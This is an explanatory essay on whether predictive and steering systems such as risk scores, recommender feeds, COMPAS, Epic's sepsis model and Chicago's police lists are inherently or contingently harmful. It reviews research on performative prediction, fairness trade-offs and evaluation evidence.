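# Whether systems that predict and steer people can be made safe

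## How systems predict and steer people, and what the dispute is about

Banks, courts, welfare offices and social-media companies use computer systems that estimate what a particular person will do, and they act on the estimate. A lender estimates whether an applicant will repay and sets the interest rate accordingly. A social-media company estimates which posts a user will click on and puts them at the top of the user's feed, the ranked list of posts shown in the app. Most such systems rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records that went together with a given outcome and applies them to new people, rather than following a rule someone wrote by hand.

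Some critics hold that these systems are harmful by nature, so the only remedy is to stop using them. Others blame particular choices, such as a badly chosen goal or a punitive response. Trying to repair the systems would waste money if the first group is right, but a ban would lose any good a better version would have done if the second group is right.

### The prediction loop

These systems go through the same four steps, whatever their purpose. The operator first records behaviour, such as repayments, school absences, arrests or clicks. A model trained on the records then predicts an outcome for one person, often as a risk score, a number estimating how likely that person is to, say, leave school or be shot. Next, the operator or its software acts on the prediction, for example by refusing a loan, sending an inspector or moving a post up the page. Finally, the operator records what the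 person did and adds this to the data that will train the next version of the model.

A model can predict only what somebody has recorded, and the recorded outcome (the target) often stands in for what the operator actually cares about (the construct). Courts care about crime, but their data hold arrests, which do not accurately reflect crime where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The operator's actions also affect what gets recorded. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the lending company Upstart, whose model has data on defaults only for people who received a loan, so the data do not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, users of a feed click on a post partly because it was at the top, and the click is then recorded as evidence of their taste.

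### Deciding about people and acting on them

The action takes two forms. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) distinguishes processes in which software makes the decision, as when a payday lender's system approves or refuses a loan, from those in which the targeted person still decides but software arranges the options. Yeung's example of the second is search engines. Users can look through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice open only those on the first page or two, so the ranking largely determines which ones they open.

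Yeung sorts systems by who makes the final choice, so police and inspection lists count as guidance because an official still picks whom to visit. For judging harm, it helps more to ask whom the system works on. One family of systems decides about a person. It includes loans, bail and inspections, even where an official signs the decision, because the person concerned has no say in it. Wang and colleagues' term "predictive optimisation" fits this family best. It means using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The other family, which includes feeds, adverts and chatbots, acts on a person's attention or beliefs. Any effect happens through what the user sees and comes to want or think, rather than through refusing the user something.

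The difference affects the evidence, because a family that loses a benefit can point to a decision and perhaps appeal against it, whereas a feed may shift millions of people slightly without any of them noticing. Yeung illustrates the scale by comparing a speed hump, which slows one or two vehicles at a time, with a single change by Facebook, which can reach millions of users at once. The guidance also adapts, as when Google Maps works out a new route after a driver ignores a suggested turn.

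### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative" and built a formal theory of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, explain that such a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic forecast says that a road is clear, drivers can switch to that road and fill it up.

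A system can become more accurate by changing its users rather than learning about them, which should worry anyone who judges a system by its accuracy. Suppose that 60 in every 100 users click when a feed shows them a political post. A rule that predicts a click from everybody is wrong about 40 users in 100. The company could lower that error by learning that most of the 40 only read about sport, and no longer predicting clicks from them. It could also keep the rule and change the users. If months of the feed's selections make people more likely to click on politics, until 90 in 100 do so, the same rule is wrong about only 10, even though the company has learned nothing about any user.

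Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat learning and steering as two separate ways to predict well, and their way of breaking down error fits the example. The error after the change equals the error on the users as they were (40 points) plus the effect of the change in the users (minus 30 points). All of the improvement comes from steering, which in general means acting on people so that their behaviour, preferences or beliefs change in the direction the system is optimised for.

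Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how a company might exploit this through malice or carelessness. In their fictitious scenario, a platform wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers, and the two firms agree to treat heavy use of the app while driving as the sign of risk. The platform predicts the usage of a sample of drivers a week ahead and shares the predictions with the insurer. During the week, it varies the volume and type of notifications to push each driver's usage towards the predicted figure. The predictions then look excellent, but the drivers with high scores have driven more dangerously than they otherwise would have, which is against the insurer's interest. Shmueli and Tafti offer no new evidence that any platform does this, and their scenario shows only that good accuracy figures cannot rule it out.

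*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find predictions that satisfy rigorous guarantees of validity while actively shaping outcomes. Such predictions are not always desirable, the paper adds, so stricter statistical tests alone cannot ensure good outcomes. Checking a model on its existing users may also mislead. In the worst case that *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses, the people in the sample come to fulfil the predictions while the wider population moves against those predictions.

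According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), such effects occur wherever a model makes predictions about people. That is too broad for forecasts nobody uses, but about right for systems built to act on their forecasts. The effects are not necessarily bad. For example, a school might predict which pupils will leave and then help them stay, hoping to prove the predictions wrong.

### Inherent harm, contingent harm and the burden of proof

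Inherent harm comes from features that any system that predicts and steers people must have, so no redesign can remove the harm unless the system stops doing those things. Contingent harm depends on a choice of target, action, owner or setting that someone could have made differently.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes many such choices in optimisation generally. Somebody has to decide what the objective is, which options are available, which constraints apply and how to measure each quantity. An advertiser may target adverts to maximise engagement, which includes clicks, views, replies and time spent. The advert that scores best on that measure may still be bad for society. Contingent harm can also be common and hard to fix. If every company in a market earns its money from engagement, every feed may have the same fault, even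 though the technique doesn't require it.

The claim that these systems are inherently harmful covers every system in the class, so one safe system would refute it, however many harmful welfare models had been found. Someone defending the claim against an apparent counterexample can argue that the system is less safe than it looks, which is a matter for evidence, or that it does not belong to the class. The second reply needs care. Wang and colleagues suggest several repairs, including testing decisions as interventions and replacing complex models with simple ones that people can inspect, and they remark that each repair moves the system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimisation. If every successful repair took a system out of the class, the claim of inherent harm would be true by definition, and it would not help a city council decide whether to build the repaired version.

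A flaw can also be inherent to a system even when the harm it causes is not. Wang and colleagues describe a set of flaws as inherent to predictive optimisation, but the flaws seem to matter little in one of their own examples, a travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday and sends those people adverts. The agency's system meets the definition and has the flaws, but Wang and colleagues do not regard it as necessarily illegitimate, because the decision matters so little to the people concerned. How much damage a flaw does depends on the stakes, which somebody chooses.

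They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, and that whoever wants to deploy one must first show why it is not harmful. At present, they complain, civil society has to prove the harm again and again. Their conclusion is weaker than the word "inherent" suggests, and they accept that some applications may differ enough from those they studied to overcome the flaws.

One safe system does not refute a presumption of this kind. Drug regulators presume that a new medicine is unproven until trials show otherwise, and they keep that rule each time a medicine passes. To weaken the presumption, a critic would have to show that safe systems are common, or that demanding proof in advance prevents more good than harm. A serious argument for the second claim is that the new system must be proven while the old practice continues, and Wang and colleagues concede that governments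 rarely evaluate their existing policies.

### What a system could do, and what it did

Much of the alarm about these systems concerns what somebody might do with them, while much of the reassurance concerns what studies have found so far, so both can be correct. Three questions help separate potential use from actual use. The first is what someone who controls the system could do with it, which concerns potential use. The other two, what its owner set it to do and what changed because of it, concern actual use.

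*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the most it could change the people on its platform, on average, through any one action open to it, such as deploying a different ranking rule. An experiment on a single action therefore gives only a lower bound. If researchers alter a feed in one way and users barely change, the firm may still have other actions with larger effects. A firm with great power may also never have used it, so high performative power doesn't show that the firm has changed its users. The power depends on the market as well as the software. In the paper's theoretical model, it is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user, and competition between just two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

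Measuring a system's effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A pupil with a high risk score who stays in school might have stayed anyway. The cleanest comparison is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to get the system or go without, so they can attribute later differences in outcome to the system. Few owners of a risk score or a feed have to run such a trial before launch.

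Whether a system is safe also depends on what "safe" means. The least demanding meaning is that the system is no worse than the practice it replaces. Predictive optimisation usually replaces either bureaucratic rules, which tend to be crude, or human judgment, which Wang and colleagues describe as noisy, costly and biased. They allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its flaws without causing other serious harms. The comparison works well for a bail score, which replaces a judge's intuition. It is much less clear what practice a feed replaces. A feed could be compared with a newspaper editor, a chronological list or no feed at all, and the verdict would be different in each case.

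A system may instead count as safe if it is beneficial on balance. A welfare-fraud model could fail this test even if it improved on the inspectors' old methods, because the inspections as a whole could still do more harm than good. Someone must also add up gains and losses that fall on different people, such as the taxpayer who saves money and the claimant who is wrongly investigated.

In the most demanding sense, a system is safe only if nobody can use it to do serious harm. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of patients' voices, with the patients' consent and in the hope of treating them better. An insurer later obtains the model and runs it on people who phone to apply for cover. The model fails the test even if the hospital's own use of it is wholly beneficial.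 Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the mere existence of a trained model carries some inherent risk, but that this risk shrinks as public control over the model's possible uses grows.

The answer depends largely on what "safe" means. If it means that a system cannot be seriously misused, the claim that these systems are inherently dangerous is fairly easy to defend, because almost any list of vulnerable people would also be useful to someone who wanted to harm them. If it means that a system is no worse than what it replaced, one well-run system that replaced a poor one is enough to refute the claim.

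Nine cases bear on the question. Four concern deciding about people: the Princeton argument against predicting individuals' futures, the lists of people that police drew up in Chicago and Xinjiang, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, and the risk scores meant to direct help in schools and child protection. Another four concern steering people: simulated recommenders, field experiments on the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit, chatbots trained on users' approval, and political persuasion from Cambridge Analytica to current AI. The ninth, the European Union's AI Act, covers both and bans certain uses outright.

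## The Princeton argument against predicting individuals' futures

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by three Princeton researchers and Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research, argues that systems that make decisions about people share faults that no technical fix removes. Wang and colleagues define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict future outcomes and make decisions about the individuals concerned.

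A system must meet all three conditions, which excludes much software that has drawn similar criticism. PredPol, a policing program, forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there, but it makes no decisions about particular people. Indiana's welfare software made no predictions and applied eligibility rules that officials had written by hand. A college's admissions model would fit the definition if it predicted each applicant's first-year grades and the college admitted the top scorers, but not if it was trained to imitate admissions officers. Wang and colleagues do not vouch for the excluded systems, which may be objectionable for other reasons.

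To find real examples, they reviewed 387 news reports, academic papers, competition descriptions and web pages, and identified 47 possible cases. They chose eight that were still in use, had enough public documentation to criticise, and involved important decisions affecting many people. The eight cover pretrial release, child protection, hiring, college dropout, lending, suicide prevention, medical care and life insurance.

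According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a plain-language summary of the project, the team also read more than 100 papers on the weaknesses of such systems and selected seven criticisms. They concluded that all seven applied to all eight systems they checked, making 56 combinations. But for 34 of the 56, including all seven for the life-insurance product Velogica, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, such as a study of a similar system or their own reasoning. They blame developers' secrecy, which is plausible, but those 34 claims are still not established. The eight are also among the highest-stakes systems on the list, so they are weak evidence about the other 39.

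Wang and colleagues illustrate the faults with an invented US state, West Dakota, which replaces its minimum driving age with a driving test and a risk evaluation, in which a model predicts whether an applicant will have an accident within a year. Officials expect 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a stand-in, and their data contain nobody under 16. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. There is an appeals process for those who fail, but nobody can tell them what grounds they have for an appeal.

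The story is useful because the things that go wrong in it have separate causes, some of which look much easier to remove than others. It proves nothing about real states, since the state in it is invented and its inventors were free to make everything go wrong at once.

### Faults that depend on somebody's choice

ImpactPro, a product of the health company Optum, picks out patients for extra care. The extra care is meant for people with great medical need, but the model predicts patients' healthcare costs. Wang and colleagues draw on a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found the product racially biased. Black patients often have worse access to care, so less is spent on treating them than on treating equally sick white patients. A model could therefore predict every patient's costs perfectly and still rank a Black patient below a white patient who was no sicker.

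Optum could avoid this fault by training the model on a measure of health instead. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the health system may have wanted to cut costs all along, in which case the target matched the goal and the goal was the problem. For some outcomes, such as crime, nobody has a better measure, because no dataset lists the crimes that police never heard about.

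The people a system scores may also differ from those in its training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A cut-off that suits the average jurisdiction labels too many defendants in those places dangerous, and courts detain too many of them. Local data and a local cut-off would fix much of this, though not permanently. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades even though they stop working within years.

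Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, to help predict which defendants will miss a hearing or reoffend, and they respond with bail or jail. Yet reminding defendants of their court date reduces missed hearings, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, while higher bail can make reoffending more likely. The model's accuracy doesn't show either effect, because the model estimates what will happen, not which response would help. In medicine, accuracy can hide harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients do badly and the predictions look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) demonstrates this problem mathematically in a deliberately simple setting.

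A court or hospital can guard against this by testing the whole procedure, including the response to the prediction, and comparing the results with those of the old practice. Such a test can take years, since a lender, for example, may wait that long to learn whether a borrower defaults. Researchers have run such trials on scores that direct help to students, with mixed results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four from the Princeton paper, proposes that designers study the prediction, the official's decision and the eventual outcome together. This suggests that the four think the fault can be fixed.

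Cost is the main obstacle to proper appeals. The lender Upstart uses more than 1,600 pieces of data about each customer. Lenders that use its model notify applicants they reject, and applicants can correct faulty documents, but outsiders don't know how the model weighs the data, so an applicant cannot argue that it weighs them wrongly. A proper appeal requires an explanation and a review by a member of staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, shows how much harm can follow when people cannot correct errors.

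Still, an institution can decide to pay for appeals or choose a simpler formula. Wang and colleagues themselves report that, on a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can calculate by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. The fault is also not limited to prediction. Barocas and colleagues describe software that applied handwritten rules to decide who qualified for a state-funded carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

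The last fault in this group arises because people respond to being scored. When officials considered allocating donor kidneys by a score called LYFT, which predicted how long each patient would live after a transplant, critics noticed that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have a better chance of a transplant. Patients would therefore have had less reason to look after their kidneys, which was one reason the score was rejected. COMPAS has a cruder version of the problem, because its questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and they can easily guess which answer is safer. A designer can drop questions that are easy to fake, but the remaining information tends to be about things people cannot change about themselves, and many people would think it unfair to be judged on those.

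### The limits of predicting a life

COMPAS also provides the best-known evidence that more data may add very little. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that the tool uses answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, to give a score from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labelled high risk. Wang and colleagues report that Dressel and Farid nearly matched COMPAS with a simple linear model that had only two inputs. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to read 50 short descriptions of real defendants each and predict who would reoffend within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that the participants were correct 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

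The experiment is a poor guide to how well judges perform, because someone had already reduced each case to a few relevant facts. But it does cast doubt on whether the other 135 inputs added much. Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in a study that collected thousands of pieces of data about each child. Machine learning predicted the children's later well-being about as badly as simple models with a few variables did.

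Some of the causes of a crime or a lost job have not happened yet when the prediction is made, and some leave no record, so more engineering cannot supply them. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) advises decision makers to expect inaccurate predictions of life outcomes from both people and algorithms. The limit is inherent, at least for social outcomes, but it does not affect everyone equally. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points went on to reoffend, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. These groups are small, but they suggest that a parole board could release high scorers early with little risk. If it kept all 25 low scorers in prison, it would hold six who would not have reoffended.

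Wang and colleagues' other main example of the limit is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US health-technology company, released it in 2017 and claimed an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing by coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. A 2021 study measured Epic's tool at 0.63, meaning it put 37 in every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues add that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

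Later work supports the low figure for that version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an average of 0.65. Individual results vary widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests that ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

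Epic then built a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The failure of 2017 was therefore mostly specific to one product. Sepsis was also a weak example because Wang and colleagues' claim about limits on prediction concerns social outcomes, which they contrast with more regular biological ones.

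The second version still raises many false alarms, a problem that affects every prediction of a rare event. If 5 in 100 patients develop sepsis, and a good model flags 4 of them along with 10 of the other 95, only 4 of its 14 alerts are right. That may be tolerable when an alert prompts a nurse to check on a patient, but not when it sends someone to prison.

### The fairness conflict in numbers

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. As *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

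Such a gap can appear even when a score works equally well for both groups by other measures. For example, 50% of one group of 1,000 people might reoffend, and 20% of another group of the same size. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
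| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (false positive rate) | 40% | 10% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B because the groups have different base rates. The false positive rate equals *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true cases found and *v* is the share of flags that are right. The first two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups, but the last factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

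The court could equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure unequal. If it raised group B's rate to 40%, it would wrongly flag 320 people, and only 27% of its flags in that group would be right. If it lowered group A's rate to 10% while keeping 60% of its flags right, it would find only 75 of the 500 people who will reoffend, or 15%. Wang and colleagues describe the conflict as one between equal false positive rates and calibration, which means that a given score stands for the same risk in every group. Strictly, the conflict also involves a third measure, the share of true cases the court finds, because the court can have both if it accepts missing far more true cases in one group.

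The conflict is inherent unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It applies equally to a judge who decides without software, because the arithmetic holds for any method of sorting people into two categories. Software mainly makes the result easier to count. The harm from a wrong flag also depends on the response, since being jailed by mistake is far worse than being offered help by mistake. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the 50% and 20% base rates comes from using arrests as the target.

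### When a forecast is enough

One reply to Wang and colleagues comes from an earlier paper, in which Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. They called these decisions "prediction policy problems". Their example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the chance of rain, so the person needs only a forecast. If many public decisions are like this, then in those cases predicting the outcome is enough to know what to do about it.

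Wang and colleagues answer that such problems are rare, and that they have found no real example where knowing the effects of the options was unnecessary. They criticize Kleinberg and colleagues' main example, hip and knee replacement. A patient who dies within a year of the operation suffers the pain of surgery and gets little benefit, so a model that predicts death could help hospitals give the operation to someone else. By Kleinberg and colleagues' own figures, replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, almost four for every futile operation avoided.

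That ratio does not settle the matter, because surgeons would still operate on other patients. The proper comparison is between what the postponed patients lose and what their replacements gain. Wang and colleagues have a stronger objection when they point out that the model does not estimate the gain. It treats everyone with the same risk of death as benefiting equally, though patients recover at different speeds and some would gladly take the risk. They also concede that their objection is weaker if hospitals use the model only to reallocate the operations of the riskiest 1%. The reply therefore does not remove the need for a second kind of knowledge, but that need is less pressing when a system acts only on extreme cases.

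### Judges and written rules

Another reply is that people make the same mistakes. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas predict behaviour at least as well as experts do, and Recht reviews the evidence since then. Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons. Formulas were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were about equally accurate in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A court that replaces a well-made score with unaided judgment should not expect its predictions to improve.

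Recht thinks the contest is rigged, though not through any fault in the studies. Its judges score on averages and give both sides the same records, which all but ensures that counting past cases will win. Suppose 70 of every 100 borrowers with identical records repay their loans. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p* of repaying, and the penalty is the squared distance between *p* and what happens (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The average penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.7, the group's actual rate.

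An expert can do better by noticing something outside the records. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted this but replied that experts who claim such insight should have their success rate counted too. Recht objects that a doctor or trial judge often weighs benefits that no average captures, and that the person affected cares about their own case. The objection is a good reason to leave officials some discretion, but it is not evidence that they use it well.

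Written rules also have weaknesses. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Barocas and colleagues discuss, studied how US housing authorities decide who gets help with rent. The authorities put veterans ahead of households that spend a very large share of their income on rent, and rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the purpose of the scheme. To use machine learning, they would at least have had to name a target. West Dakota's former age limit for driving was also crude because it treated every 15-year-old as unfit to drive and every 16-year-old who passed the test as fit.

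Wang and colleagues concede much of this and still prefer categories for many purposes. They cite the first months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, when doses were scarce. A model could have ranked everyone by risk of death, but officials gave priority to groups, including the elderly, health workers and people with weak immune systems. People could understand the order and argue about it, and officials could use it to reward health workers for the danger they had faced. When even broad categories offer too little to choose between candidates, as with research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

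In the vaccine example, they concede more than they intend. Officials put the elderly near the front because age strongly predicts death from COVID-19, so the preferred alternative also relied on prediction. Its advantages were that the public could see the reasons and that risk was only one of them. A designer could build both features into a simple score.

### The institution around the score

Narayanan, one of the four authors, has since argued that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of laws, officials, software and appeals, which he calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy", and that a statistical test of the software alone has little bearing on it. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics, he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes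 they had not committed, or to a procedure they could not challenge.

After Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk score, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Researchers traced the gap to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the software would not have revealed this difference between judges, and correcting the score would not have fixed it.

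Much the same applies to the benefits that supporters expect. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. But the simulation assumes that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations. In New Jersey, which adopted risk scores in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%, according to Liu and colleagues. They warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such scores from that of the wider reforms introduced with them.

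Someone also has to decide how dangerous a person must be before jail is justified, and more accurate predictions would not settle that. Stevenson and Mayson asked members of the public to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even short stays were so bad that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. If they are right, a better score would not justify detaining people based on predictions, but their objection would not apply to a score used to decide who gets a reminder or a lift to court.

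An institution may also do more good by spending money on assessing more people than on improving its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two. An agency that can assess 10 people in every 100 when 20 need help will miss half of those in need even if its predictions are perfect. In the paper's mathematical model, and in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, extra capacity usually did more good than a similar improvement in prediction. The exceptions were systems that explained almost none or almost all of the differences between people. The comparison leaves out costs, which each agency must add. It also assumes that assessing someone unnecessarily does no harm, so it does not apply to policing or detention.

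### What a developer would have to show

Wang and colleagues changed the wording of the Princeton argument between versions. In the 2022 abstract, they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that their concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms". A draft from February 2023 contains both phrases, so the change seems to be one of emphasis. They treat keeping promises as a minimum requirement for legitimacy, and developers have promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

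The later wording is easier to defend but applies to fewer systems. A court that claims only to make fewer errors than its judges did has promised much less than a company advertising fast, fair and accurate decisions, and it could keep its promise even if both inherent faults remained. Neither fault makes a beneficial system impossible. Imperfect prediction and unequal errors come with every method of deciding about uncertain futures, including the methods that a ban would bring back. The other five faults depend on choices that an owner can change.

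The argument does support requiring evidence before use. The eight systems were in use even though their owners had not shown that they had dealt with most of the seven faults. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions for developers and would not let those without satisfactory answers proceed. They would ask for more evidence where a public body makes the decision, where the person has no alternative, where the consequences are severe, and where the system assigns a burden rather than an opportunity. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions. A college that uses a dropout score to offer extra tutoring would need far less evidence, unless it also used the score to push students out.

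## Lists of people predicted to be in danger or dangerous: Chicago and Xinjiang

In the 2010s, two groups in Chicago used police records to list people who were likely to get shot. The police department told its officers to contact the people on its list. A partnership of researchers and charities used its own list to offer men a job and therapy. In some of the same years, the authorities in Xinjiang, China, used a much larger data system to pick out people, and officials then sent many of them to detention camps. Comparing the three programmes helps show how much of the harm comes from a prediction and how much from what the owner of the list does next.

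### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

The Chicago Police Department introduced its Strategic Subjects List in March 2013, using a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two inputs. The first was how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims. The second was the number of links one step further away, where someone arrested with the person had also been arrested with a future victim. Both inputs covered five years, and recent links had more weight.

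For some people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. The developers did not trust figures that high and capped them at 500. Staff at police headquarters were then supposed to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone at the cap. They also used police intelligence, so the 426 people on the final list were not simply the highest scorers.

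The department called the people on the list "persons of interest" and left its district commanders to decide what to do about them. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. About two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. The advice senior officers gave included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. In most districts, the response was more contact with the police, who visited people at home or approached them if they happened to see them. In one district, the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them that they were in danger.

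The department refused to choose at random who went on the list, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with at least one link to a homicide victim. Many of them had scores as high as those of people on the list. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and risk, and adjusted for the remaining differences. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. The listed people were 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

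The last figure rests on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. It was also the only one of five outcomes that differed significantly, so chance could explain much of it. If the effect is real, being listed may have led people to commit more shootings, or the list may have led police to arrest more of those who did. Saunders and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because the department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. They add that this may have improved justice by identifying more offenders. But it was an odd use for a list of likely victims, and it did not measurably protect them.

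The model also predicted homicides poorly. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. Listed people were killed at a far higher rate than the city's average, but still only 0.7% of them were killed that year.

By July 2018, the list had grown to include scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Later versions predicted whether someone would be involved in a shooting within 18 months, as either victim or offender, without distinguishing between the two. They covered everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor traffic offence, but left out shooting victims with no arrest record because the department had no identification number for them.

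Police used the scores both to offer help and to punish. High scorers could receive a visit from police and outreach workers, who put them in touch with social services. But anyone visited because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The Chicago Police Department's *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015) includes being on the list and having been the victim of a shooting among the criteria for a programme that seeks tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. The Daily Herald reported that police also used the scores to choose targets for busts.

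The department did little to control who saw the scores or how people interpreted them. Every sworn officer could look them up, and officers began writing them into arrest reports in 2015. The sheriff's office also had access, and prosecutors sometimes received the scores with a defendant's records. One district commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. The scores were also out of date, because nobody recalculated them between August 2016 and January 2019.

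The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. The department had received $3.8 million in grants but still could not run the model without the university. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth.

### Predicting who will be shot

A later model made much better forecasts from Chicago's police records. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used records on 643,975 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. The model's 1,411 inputs covered each person's arrests, the crimes they had suffered, and the records of people connected to them through earlier incidents. The researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested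 it on 327,181 people over a period starting in April 2018.

They chose to predict victims because arrests are a poor measure of who commits shootings. In the early 2010s, police made an arrest in under half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than 10% of its non-fatal shootings. A model trained on those arrests could inherit any police bias, and nobody could measure how much, because no record exists of who committed the other shootings. Victims are much easier to count because almost everyone who survives a shooting seeks medical care, and Illinois law requires health workers to report gunshot wounds to the police.

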